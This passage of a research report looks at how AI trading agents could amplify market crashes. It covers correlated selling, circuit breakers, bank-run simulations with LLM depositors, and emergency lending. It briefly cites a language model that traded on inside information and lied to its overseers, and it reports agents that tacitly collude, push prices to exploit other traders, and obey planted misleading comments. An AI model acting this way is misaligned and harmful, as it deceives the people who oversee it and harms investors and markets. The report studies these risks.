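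The agent also runs a risk check every day, whether or not the client is paying attention. Half of the agents follow a volatility target. For a client who normally holds 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18%, the agent multiplies the shareholding by 12/18, which cuts it to 40%. A client with 90% in shares has a higher target and a more volatile portfolio, so both clients' agents start selling at about the same point, when the market's volatility passes 20% a year. 30% of agents also halve the shareholding after a 15% loss. All of them trade immediately.

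Kohli measures the damage by "tail liquidation", the five-day fall in share prices that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases.

### How many investors are really deciding

Millions of clients can behave like a handful if their agents think alike. Kohli estimates the effective number of independent decision-makers, for a large number of clients, as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho+(1-\rho)H]} .$$

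Here $H$ is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, $\rho$ is the correlation between the views of different providers' models, and $h$ is the part of the variation in views that comes from clients' own circumstances. The denominator is the average correlation between two clients' views.

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes $H$ about 0.66. With $\rho=0.48$ and $h=0.4$, the average correlation is 0.49 and the effective number is 2.0. Business spending is less concentrated, which gives an effective number of 2.7. Even if clients were spread evenly over very many providers, the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because the models' outputs would still partly agree.

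The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on $h$, which Kohli assumed. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation instead of 40%, the same formula would give about 6.

The value of $\rho$ comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010, however many were included, because the models tended to deviate in the same direction.

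More capable models agreed more with each other, while sharing a provider had no significant effect on agreement. This suggests that using models from several companies would not make their decisions much more independent. The evidence is limited, though, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' opinions, so two models that responded sensibly to the same analyst would count as correlated.

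### How selling multiplies

In a price spiral, each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of $\kappa$ percent. An initial fall of $\Delta p_0$ then grows to

$$\Delta p_0\,(1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots)=\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa},$$

as long as $\kappa$ is below 1.

For example, the portfolio-insurance fund described earlier sells $1.20 of shares per $100 of its value when prices fall 1%. Suppose such funds are together worth 10% of the stock market, so that they sell 0.12% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2.5%, these sales lower prices by another 0.3%, so $\kappa=0.3$ and the original 1% fall becomes 1.43%. If the funds were worth a third of the market, $\kappa$ would reach 1 and the selling would not stop by itself.

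In Kohli's main simulation this spiral is weak because price impact follows a square-root law, so four times as much selling only doubles the fall in price. The estimated $\kappa$ was just 0.06 even in a harsher version where impact was proportional to sales, every agent had a risk rule, and agents managed 20% of the market. Most of the damage comes from agents responding to the same outside event at once, so a tool that spreads out their responses can help even when the spiral is very weak.

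### Why shared rules matter more than shared models

Tail liquidation grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Doubling the agents' share raised it by nearly 40%. Kohli also simulated a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Agents that checked every day and traded at once caused roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much tail liquidation as this adviser.

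Concentrating the clients in fewer providers did not increase tail liquidation. When agents acted strongly on their views, it was lower with a single provider (1.44%) than with independent views (2.05%), mainly because the agents' views are mostly about which shares to prefer. If a model ranks one company above another, its clients buy the first and sell the second, and the market as a whole barely moves. A volatility target, however, makes clients sell everything together, whichever model chose their shares.

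The apparent benefit of concentration comes from the square-root law. Suppose agents have already pushed one share up by 2% with four units of buying and another down by 2% with four units of selling. All the agents then sell, adding one unit of sales in each share. The first share is now 1.73% above its starting price and the second 2.24% below, so the average fall is 0.25%. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered both shares by 1%. When Kohli made impact proportional to sales, the benefit became so small that chance could explain it, so it is a poor argument for relying on one provider. The finding that concentration does not harm the whole market is more robust, but it assumes that models rarely share a view about the whole market.

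Kohli created 240 artificial economies and used data from the first half of each to forecast tail liquidation in the second half. Provider concentration had no predictive value, but an index built from the volatility of the agents' combined trading, the market's volatility and the price impact of trades explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation. A regulator who only counted AI providers would therefore miss this risk.

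Concentration led to crowding in individual shares, with many clients buying or selling the same ones. More personalized advice reduced that crowding by about 15% when agents acted strongly on their views.

### When one provider is wrong

A single provider's mistake moves the market more when that provider serves more clients. Kohli made one provider's model too pessimistic about shares for five days. Share prices fell 1.05% if the provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider made the same error, prices fell about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

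Ross and colleagues showed that a shared error can badly distort prices in a simulated market with a single asset. Given accurate information, language-model traders kept the price closer to its true value than traders who bought and sold at random. Then every agent received eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measured obedience as well as judgment. Mixing models would offer little protection when all of them read the same commentary, and it did little against the false headline in Wang and Saxena's experiment.

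Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that adding more agents cannot diversify away the risk from a shared model. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each month of an error that costs every client $100, while each agent's unrelated mistakes cost $1 on average. A fifth of the worst 5% of months will then contain the shared error. The average loss per client in those worst months is $100/5 + $1 = $21, compared with $1 without the shared error, whether there are a thousand clients or ten million.

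They conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. By the same arithmetic, dividing the clients equally among ten models with independent errors would reduce the $21 to about $12. But Ross and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether different models' errors are independent.

Kohli disagrees with Nagaraj and Lee about how much model diversity helps, largely because the two papers study different dangers. Nagaraj and Lee start with an error in the model, whereas most market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation starts with a risk rule that agents on ten different models could share. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents who defer to one another more under stress can acquire a common risk without sharing a model. Their result that only prevention works applies to harm that nobody can undo or intercept. Selling over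 several days leaves time to stop and limits in advance how much an agent can sell in one day, so it fits their idea of prevention better than it first seems. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and they have not calibrated their theory to market data.

### Which remedies worked, and what they cost

Kohli ran each remedy on the same price histories and clients used for the main version. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk and trading costs.

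| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation | Effect on clients, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each sale over 5 days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Spread each sale over 10 days | −36% | +0.54 |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap agents' net trading at 10% of daily volume once it passes 20% | −35% | 0.00 |
| Cap it at 5% once it passes 10% | −59% | +0.58 |
| 5-day sales, varied settings and the looser cap | −63% | +0.36 |
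| Ten equal providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Much more personalized views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Large random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |

Varying the settings means giving clients different volatility targets, loss thresholds and periods for estimating volatility. This achieved most of the full combination's effect at almost no cost. But in the main version of the model, every volatility target starts forcing sales at nearly the same moment, so real platforms with more varied rules would gain less.

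The right remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying their settings reduced tail liquidation by 65%, while slowing their selling reduced it by only 19%. Slower selling doesn't change the market volatility that all the agents are reacting to. When every agent used a loss threshold, slower selling reduced tail liquidation by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different shareholdings already reach a 15% loss at different times, but each then sells half of their shares at once.

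The tighter cap was in force on 54% of days, so it was more a routine limit than an emergency measure. When the looser cap was combined with the other two remedies, it applied on only 0.7% of days, because those remedies had already spread out most of the selling.

Random noise failed because agents kept changing their decisions. At the strongest setting, they replaced their holdings about 11 times a year instead of once, and clients paid for the trades. Wang and Saxena found a cheaper way to add randomness. They gave each agent its own decision cycle, which prevented most headline crashes when there were 400 agents.

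The combination reduced tail liquidation by 63%, and by between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Those tests did not confirm a benefit to clients. The effect ranged from a loss of 1.03 points a year to a gain of 2.73, and none of the results was distinguishable from zero. The safer reading is that the combination costs the average client nothing measurable. A client who needs to get out of the market during a long fall could still lose by selling over five days.

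Someone would also have to enforce the delay. If every other platform takes five days to sell, a platform that sells on the first day gets a better price for its clients. Outside traders could exploit the delay too, because a large sale on Monday may reveal four more to come. Kohli's agents can't break the rule, and the simulated market has no traders who anticipate their sales, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain with either problem present.

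### The crash of 2020 with agents added

Kohli also replayed actual share prices from several crises with agents added. In 2020 the 20 shares fell 39.7% from peak to trough. With agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. The combined remedies reduced that to 2.5 points, though with only three runs the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large.

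The agents did not deepen every crisis. In 2008 the final trough was 1.5 points shallower with them, because they sold early in a long decline and bought again as volatility eased. Their rules did the most harm in a fast crash, when their volatility estimates all jumped within days.

If AI agents replace existing investors, the replay probably overstates the damage, because prices in 2020 already reflected selling by real funds with volatility targets and the replay adds the agents' selling on top. It also assumes a far larger role for agents than they have now. Because it runs in daily steps, it can't show whether staggered selling would have helped in the minutes before a trading halt.

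### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Two older proposals work on much shorter timescales. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news changes a share's value, fast firms race to trade against outdated orders before their owners can cancel them. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) propose ending that race with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. An order would gain no advantage by arriving a millisecond before a rival's in the same batch. *Optimal auction duration* (2019) cites about a tenth of a second as the shortest interval that would remove the flaws of high-speed trading.

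A speed bump delays orders before they reach the market. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) found that, in a laboratory market, delaying all orders equally did not reduce traders' spending on speed. Delaying only some orders reduced it by 20%.

Neither proposal would do much about agents that reason for minutes. Wang and Saxena cite decision times of less than a tenth of a second for conventional algorithmic trading and four minutes for TradingAgents. IEX's delay is about 1/700,000 of those four minutes. In Wang and Saxena's false-headline test, 400 agents together sell about 470 shares a second. Auctions every tenth of a second would each receive about 47 of those shares, so buyers would face the same flow as before.

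An auction would have to wait four minutes, nearly as long as a US trading pause, to collect a full round of such decisions. Running auctions that long all day would keep prices from responding to news in between, whereas a pause imposes the wait only under stress. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence from Taiwan, where the stock exchange shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5 and then moved to continuous trading in 2020. This last change made shares in small and mid-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although individual investors in smaller companies lost more to faster traders.

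Batch auctions could still protect the owner of a slow agent. Suppose the agent has left an order to buy 100 shares at $100, and news lowers the shares' value to $96 each. The agent needs four minutes to react, so in a continuous market, the fastest program sells to it at $100. In a batch auction, several fast programs may compete to sell those 100 shares within the same tenth of a second, which pushes the price toward $96. This protection depends on having competing sellers.

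Major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea. Europe has periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but an ESMA review cited by Aldridge found that 99.9% of the orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere. In a crash, such an auction would mostly follow the falling price.

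## Binding promises and automatic emergency lending

Depositors have little reason to join a run if they know that enough others will stay, and binding promises can give them that assurance. Deposit insurance and central-bank loans can remove the reason to run entirely, by assuring depositors that the cash to pay them will be there whatever the others do.

### Three settings for a run

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested binding promises on LLM agents. Its simulator, FRAIL, has three settings, and in each, an agent's decision changes the finances the other agents face in the next round.

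In the bank run, 15 depositors hold 15 units of money and choose in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 each at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. It fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if the final value of its assets no longer covers its debts.

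Once the bank runs out of cash, it pays each withdrawal of 1 by selling assets that would have been worth 1.33 at the end. This cancels a debt of only 1.114, so the bank loses about 0.22 each time. It becomes insolvent after 8.48 units have been withdrawn, and the remaining depositors then get at most about 0.84 per unit. A depositor who had to make one final decision should therefore stay only if the bank's chance of survival seems better than about 59%.

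In debt rollover, a borrower has eight creditors, whose loans come due two at a time in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend it for another round. The borrower's assets pay nothing until round 4 and fetch only 70% of their face value if sold before they mature. If the first two creditors both demand repayment in round 1, the borrower has to sell so many assets that the rest are worth 6.87, while its remaining debts will grow to 6.89, so it can't repay the other six creditors in full.

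Crowdfunding is more forgiving. A project needs pledges from 14 of 15 investors within nine rounds and then pays each of them 1.15. Pledged money earns nothing before the launch, while idle cash earns 3% a round, so each investor would like the others to pledge first. If the project never launches, the investors get their money back.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models: gpt-5.6-sol, gpt-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5, MiniMax-M3 and the flash versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1. They ran five episodes per model in each setting. With no promises available, 77% of the banks failed, 83% of the borrowers defaulted and 23% of the projects never launched, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble.

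The simulated bank already had a kind of redemption gate, since it paid out at most 3.75 units per round. But that limit was a quarter of the original deposits, so it could delay failure only until the third round.

### Three kinds of promise

Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers money to participants who promise to stay for a set time. Anyone who accepts can't leave early. The payment is due only if the institution succeeds, but it counts as a debt from the start.

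In an unpaid agreement, the institution asks participants to sign but offers them nothing in return. Signers can see how much money the agreement covers and can leave after one round's notice.

Participants can also form a coalition without the institution. In the bank run, members can't withdraw money. They must wait three rounds to quit, and once they leave they can never rejoin. Members see one another's balances and can vote to announce the total to outsiders. The simulator enforces every promise in all three arrangements.

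The table gives the share of episodes that ended in failure.

| | No promises | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Coalitions did best in the bank run, but they saved the bank in only one more episode out of 35 than unpaid agreements did. The choice of model mattered much more. Coalitions saved the bank in only one of ten episodes with the two GPT models, but in all 25 with the five models from other companies. DeepSeek's depositors never caused the bank to fail, even without promises.

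### Why promises had to come early

The bank's accounts explain much of this. It can survive the loss of 8.48 units, so once depositors have locked in the other 6.52, about 43% of the total, everyone else can leave without breaking it. Staying then pays more whatever the rest do. Suspending withdrawals works by the same logic, except that here the depositors who can't leave have agreed to it. (This calculation is new, and it assumes that the promises last until the end.)

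The results fit it fairly well. When participants had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Waiting makes the task harder. If 5 units have already left, the bank still needs 6.52 locked in, but only 10 remain, so the owners of about two-thirds of them have to agree. In debt rollover, 26 of the 29 defaults without promises came before the borrower's first assets matured.

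Promises also seem to have reassured depositors who made none. Uncommitted depositors' reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20% with coalitions but rose toward 53% without promises. One depositor running on Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the total that others had committed and the absence of withdrawals.

Early promises may be linked to success partly because a model that is willing to commit may also be more willing to stay. The arrangements also provided newer information, since news of a promise can arrive before that round's decision, while the bank's published figures are always one round old. Fu and colleagues leave it to later work to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the news.

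### Why payment added little

Paying depositors to stay uses up the safety margin that their promises are supposed to protect. Suppose a bank has 15 depositors with one unit each, and eight of them promise to stay. If they are paid nothing for this, the bank survives even if the other seven leave. If the bank has promised each of the eight a bonus of 0.05, it owes 0.40 more and can survive withdrawals of only 6.6 units, so it fails if the other seven leave.

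Institutions in the experiment made paid offers sparingly. On average across settings, 30% of participants had committed within two rounds under paid offers, compared with 57% under unpaid agreements and 60% under coalitions. Participants gained from the payments, but the institutions were hardly better off than with no promises.

Fu and colleagues go too far in concluding that communication matters more than compensation. When they reran the bank run with four of the models under easier and harder financial conditions, paid commitments beat unpaid agreements on average in both. In the harder version, paid commitments saved 10 of 20 banks and unpaid agreements saved six. Payment also produced the highest launch rate in crowdfunding, because Claude Sonnet 5's investors launched the project every time with payment and never without it.

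### Why these agents ran so often

In the one-shot fund game, LLM investors largely followed theory, and the ECB described them as less prone to runs than Q-learning agents. This conflicts less with Fu and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they chose conditions in which the bank survives if depositors stay together but may well fail if they don't. Those conditions correspond to the middle range of the fund game, where theory allows both outcomes and the LLM investors also split.

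Closeness to the tipping point can't be the whole explanation, though. In the easier version of the bank run, the bank could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units before becoming insolvent, and it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes without promises.

Repetition probably matters more. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, the simulator draws the decision, and withdrawn money never comes back. If every depositor reports 7% in every round, about 58% of the deposits will have left after 12 rounds, enough to make the bank fail in the main version. At 20%, it fails in about the fourth round. An answer of 7% sounds like a decision to stay, and in a one-shot game it would do almost no harm. The depositors didn't know how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't easily allow for the cumulative effect. Fu and colleagues suggest a version in which agents choose either to stay or to withdraw.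 Until someone runs it, the 77% failure rate is hard to interpret.

Depositors' information is also out of date, which makes matters worse. A depositor who sees that 20% of the money was withdrawn in the last round can't tell whether withdrawals have since stopped or doubled, and the prompt includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals may mean higher risk. Investors in the one-shot game, by contrast, never saw anyone withdraw.

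The choice of models may also explain part of the contrast. The main LLM experiment in the fund game used only a DeepSeek model, and the depositors that never ran in FRAIL were also DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek's creditors made the borrower default in all five episodes that had no promises.

Five episodes are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%, and zero out of five with a rate as high as 43%. Coalitions of gpt-5.6-terra agents saved none of five banks under the main conditions but three of five under the harder ones, which suggests that chance or small changes in the set-up can affect the results considerably. All agents in an episode ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents that readily commit interact with agents that don't.

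Using such promises at a real bank would be difficult. A depositor who signs first takes a risk for everyone else's benefit, so each would rather let others sign. Customers would also have to let their agents give up access to their money. But software could organize a coalition in time. Fu and colleagues recall that customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in 2023. Thousands of people could hardly have negotiated an agreement that quickly.

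### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance needs no negotiation. If a public insurer guaranteed every deposit in FRAIL's bank at its full promised value, a depositor would get 1.114 by staying and 1 by leaving, regardless of what the others did, so no one would need to predict the others' choices.

The guarantee works only on agents that take it into account. It also leaves larger depositors with a real reason to run, since US insurance stops at $250,000. Rajan and Ruaño included this limit in the prompt for their uninsured depositors. An AI agent could spread a customer's $1 million over four banks to insure all of it. That would reduce the customer's reason to run, but the insurer would have to pay more if several banks failed.

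Investors in funds and sellers of shares have no such insurance. In an emergency, cash for them and for banks with many uninsured depositors usually has to come from a central bank. A committee of scientific advisers to the ESRB (2025), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, lists the main ways a central bank can provide it: lending to sound institutions that are short of cash, buying assets that nobody else will buy, and supplying foreign currency.

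### A crisis that outruns the central bank

People decide when to provide most emergency lending. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that AI will make crises move too fast for people to make those decisions in time.

They start from the idea that a bank pursues profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. When a shock hits, the bank has to guess which kind of day it is. If the shock will pass, the bank should hold its assets or buy more from those who panic. If a crisis is coming, it should sell and withdraw its funding from others before they do the same. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse hurt its lenders. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

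AI systems can decide whether to stay or run much faster than people can, and they may watch one another's trades for warning signs. If they all stay, they absorb the shock, but if they run, each tries to be first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a crisis that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. Small shocks would become milder and large ones worse. During calm periods, central banks could wrongly conclude from their risk measures that AI had made the system safer.

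Speed can also cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, because a bank's decision to sell depends on whether help will arrive in time. Suppose selling now costs 2% of a portfolio, selling last in a crisis costs 30%, and a shock has a 10% chance of becoming a crisis. The central bank needs a day to act. If crises take a week, its loans arrive before the worst losses, so the bank can wait. If crises take an hour, the loans come too late. Waiting then costs 3% on average, so the bank sells. If many banks make the same calculation, their sales can bring on the crisis, even if none of them has become more pessimistic about the shock.

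The argument is a forecast, and its time scale is the least certain part. Flash crashes unfold in minutes, but a run on a bank's funding also depends on contracts, and a lender usually can't demand early repayment of a loan due next month. In Danielsson's own timetable for an AI-era crisis, demands for extra collateral build up over hours to days. Banks still give AI little autonomy, although Danielsson says their treasury departments, which manage cash, are among its largest users.

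Markets already move much faster than officials respond. Danielsson estimates that an official response usually takes days to weeks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, which Danielsson directs, warns that by the time supervisors notice an abnormal price move, cash may already have drained from the market.

### Lending without waiting for a decision

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators reach set levels. Banks, and possibly other firms large enough to matter in important markets, would get cash or securities without anyone having to approve the loan. Borrowers would have to pledge collateral, and the central bank would lend less than its value, a discount known as a haircut.

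A central bank could also use an AI system to choose its response during a crisis. The authorities would first connect their systems directly to those of private firms. They could then test how each firm's AI would react to, say, a 5% fall in bond prices, without seeing the firm's data, and combine the results to find out whether many firms would sell at once. In an emergency, the central bank's system would test several interventions this way and carry out the best one, automatically or under human supervision.

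The simple trigger looks more workable than the AI strategist. An AI's answer to a hypothetical question is useful only if the AI would act the same way in a real crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers about it. Danielsson also warns that AI is least reliable in rare, extreme events, and that authorities will probably end up using the same few models as the firms they supervise. A central bank's AI could then miss the same dangers as the firms' AIs. People can examine a fixed trigger before a crisis, although it can also be wrong.

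The bank in FRAIL shows what terms an automatic loan would need. To pay all 15 units without selling anything, the bank would have to borrow about 0.92 against each unit of its assets. That is more than the 0.85 each unit fetches in a hurried sale, but well below the 1.131 it pays at the end. If the loan costs no more than the 11.4% the bank would have paid its depositors, withdrawals do not harm the bank. Depositors who stay are sure to be repaid, so the bank may never need the loan. A loan of only 0.85 per unit of assets would leave the bank about 1 unit short, so a run would still be possible.

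A useful facility must therefore lend more than panicked buyers would pay, which is dangerous if the buyers are right. If the assets turn out to be worth 0.80, the central bank loses 0.12 on each unit. A price trigger can't distinguish a panic from a justified fall, so the central bank would have to value the assets and set the haircut before the crisis, and keep both up to date.

### Agents that count on a rescue

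The oldest objection to emergency lending is moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Automatic lending strengthens this objection because it lets a program put a price on the rescue.

Suppose a bank gives up $20 million a year by keeping $1 billion in cash that would earn two percentage points more if it were lent out. If the bank could instead borrow $1 billion from the central bank for one month every 20 years, at two points above its normal rate, the extra interest would average about $80,000 a year. A human treasurer who did this calculation might still keep some cash out of caution. An agent told to minimize costs would keep only what the rules require, and similar agents at other banks would do the same. Banks would then need emergency loans more often.

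Haircuts protect the central bank but do little to change this calculation. An annual fee for access to the facility would reduce the saving, and a fee of 2% of the promised loan would eliminate it in the example. A higher minimum for liquid assets would work more directly. The ESRB's advisers say the danger of faster deposit runs may justify tighter liquidity requirements.

Another defense for central banks is to leave firms unsure whether they will get help. By Danielsson and Uthemann's reasoning, that uncertainty makes private AI join a run. An agent that expects a rescue takes more risk in good times, but one that doubts it will come sells sooner in bad times, so one announcement can't solve both problems. If crises really do take minutes, guaranteed help with strict rules on cash and collateral seems better, because central banks would have no time to remove the doubt once selling had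 begun. The case for giving up discretion is much weaker if crises still take days.

The ESRB's advisers are more cautious. They think existing tools will probably be enough once regulators adjust them, but they suggest that central banks check whether they can lend to more kinds of institution and do so much faster, perhaps with AI managing the lending. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened a lending facility for financial firms other than banks.

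As a compromise, the central bank could make only the first loan automatic. It would lend for one night against collateral it had already examined, and staff would decide the next morning whether to renew the loan. Agents would know that cash was available when people couldn't respond, and the central bank would keep its discretion over longer support. But a fund that expected staff to refuse the renewal would have a reason to sell before morning.

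## Agents that learn to exploit the rule

A trader who knows that trading stops after a 7% fall will plan around the halt. Software that searches for the most profitable action treats a published rule like any other feature of the market, such as trading costs or opening hours. Designers of circuit breakers therefore have to predict what agents will do once they know the rule, and past data can be misleading.

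### Thresholds fitted to old behavior

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the use of past data to predict the effects of a new policy. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that behavior measured under one policy is partly a response to that policy, so it may not hold under another. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but governments could not rely on higher inflation to reduce unemployment, because the relationship broke down once people expected the inflation.

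Suppose a fund without a gate has had 40 days on which withdrawals passed 4% of its assets, and withdrawals passed 5% on only four of those days. If the fund adds a gate at 5%, and agents watch the figures and act on them, the gate could close on nearly all such days, even though no more investors need cash than before. The investor in the earlier gate example should leave once the chance of being locked in passes 2%, and by the fund's records that chance is already 10% when withdrawals pass 4%. A manager who concludes from these records that the gate would rarely close could therefore be wrong.

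Replacing human traders with software can make past data misleading even if the rule stays the same. Goldstein (2026) warns in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that lessons from human behavior may not carry over to markets full of autonomous algorithms. A regulator who introduces a new threshold now has past data that reflect both a different rule and different traders. Because some agents keep learning, even data from the first year under the new rule may go out of date.

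### Collusion without an agreement

Learning agents adapt to one another as well as to rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which only two traders, both Q-learning agents, know an asset's true value. The more these two agents trade, the closer they push the price to that value, and the less they earn on each share.

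Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each share bought raises the price by one cent. If the two agents compete, each buys 400 shares. The price rises by $8, and each agent earns $1,600. If each bought only 300, the price would rise by $6 and each would earn $1,800. But either agent could then cheat by buying 450, which would earn it $2,025 and leave the other with $1,350.

The Q-learning agents learned to hold back even though they couldn't communicate and each pursued only its own profit. How they did so depended on how much random trading by others obscured the price. Regulators generally assume that people need to communicate to keep up this kind of restraint.

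When there was little random trading and many long-term investors ignored short-term news, each agent learned to watch the last price. It traded cautiously after a moderate move, but after a larger one, which usually meant that someone had traded aggressively, both agents traded aggressively for about two rounds. In the example above, cheating gains $225 and each round of competition costs $200, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. The agents captured about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, which put their profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared.

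The agents had in effect learned their own threshold. They ignored an outside order equal to 0.25% of their usual trade, but orders of 2.5% and 15% provoked similarly aggressive trading. They couldn't distinguish an outsider's order from cheating, so a modest disturbance could set off a burst of trading.

When random trading was heavy, the last price revealed little about the other agent. Aggressive trades then sometimes lost heavily because other traders happened to be trading in the same direction. The agents gave those trades low scores, stopped trying them and never discovered that they were profitable on average. This error, which is close to the hot stove effect, raised both agents' profits because both traded less aggressively. Dou and colleagues call the learned punishment "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected news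 less accurately and the market became less liquid, meaning an order of a given size moved the price further.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these agents had none. The objection is partly about the definition of collusion, but the distinction affects the remedy. Hiding or delaying price information could disrupt punishment but would not correct a learning error.

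Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether trading agents punish cheating. They copied a running market, made one agent trade more aggressively in one copy, and compared the other agent's behavior in the two. The Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but the other agent didn't respond, and cheating would have been profitable. This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because in their theory punishment works only if enough long-term investors are present, and Tran and Yu's market has none.

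Language models seldom punished, either. In a related game in which firms set prices, Tran and Yu prompted nine models without training them, and only one punished. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an exchange that searched agents' written reasoning for signs of collusion could raise many false alarms.

None of these markets has a circuit breaker, but weaker competition could make one less useful. Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes algorithms that stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices. If such algorithms supplied most of the bids in a reopening auction, a halt could attract many buyers and still lead to a poor price.

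Restraint is more welcome when agents have to sell quickly. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained two agents that each had to sell a block of shares by a deadline. Every sale lowers the price for both, so in the competitive outcome each sells heavily at the start to sell before the other. Both would lose less by selling equal amounts at every step. Agents that saw only the current price stayed near the competitive outcome. Agents that also saw earlier prices and their own earlier trades often sold more slowly and both lost less, although even with longer training they never sold equal amounts at every step. An exchange that hid past prices to prevent collusion might therefore cause agents to sell heavily at the start again.

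### Agents that move the price

A later paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies planning agents, which anticipate how today's actions will shape later conditions. Goldstein reports that these agents learned, again without communicating, to exaggerate price moves that began with real news. They profited at the expense of trend-followers, who buy because the price is rising or sell because it is falling. Simpler Q-learning agents, which only react to past results, did not learn to do this. The planning agents made prices more volatile, so Goldstein considers them a threat to stability as well as to competition.

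Trend-followers are easy to exploit because their reactions are predictable. A public halt threshold could make other traders just as predictable if many of them rush to sell as the price nears it. An agent might then profit by pushing the price toward the threshold. The Wharton simulations don't test this because they contain no halts.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that learning agents find manipulation only under certain conditions. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built a market in which a trader could, on average, profit just by moving the price. They trained an agent on 500 practice episodes without telling it how prices responded to trades. The agent made a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low or intermediate. At the highest of the three volatility levels, neither the agent nor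 a strategy based on full knowledge of the market made a detectable profit in 1,000 tests.

That highest level is the most realistic, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the volatility of Microsoft's shares, and the intermediate level is less than a fifth of it. The reward formula may also have helped the agent by favoring trades in one direction until the last step, when the simulation forced the agent to close its position. The result is still a concern for very calm markets, where a rival method that had to estimate the market's parameters from 500 trading records lost money.

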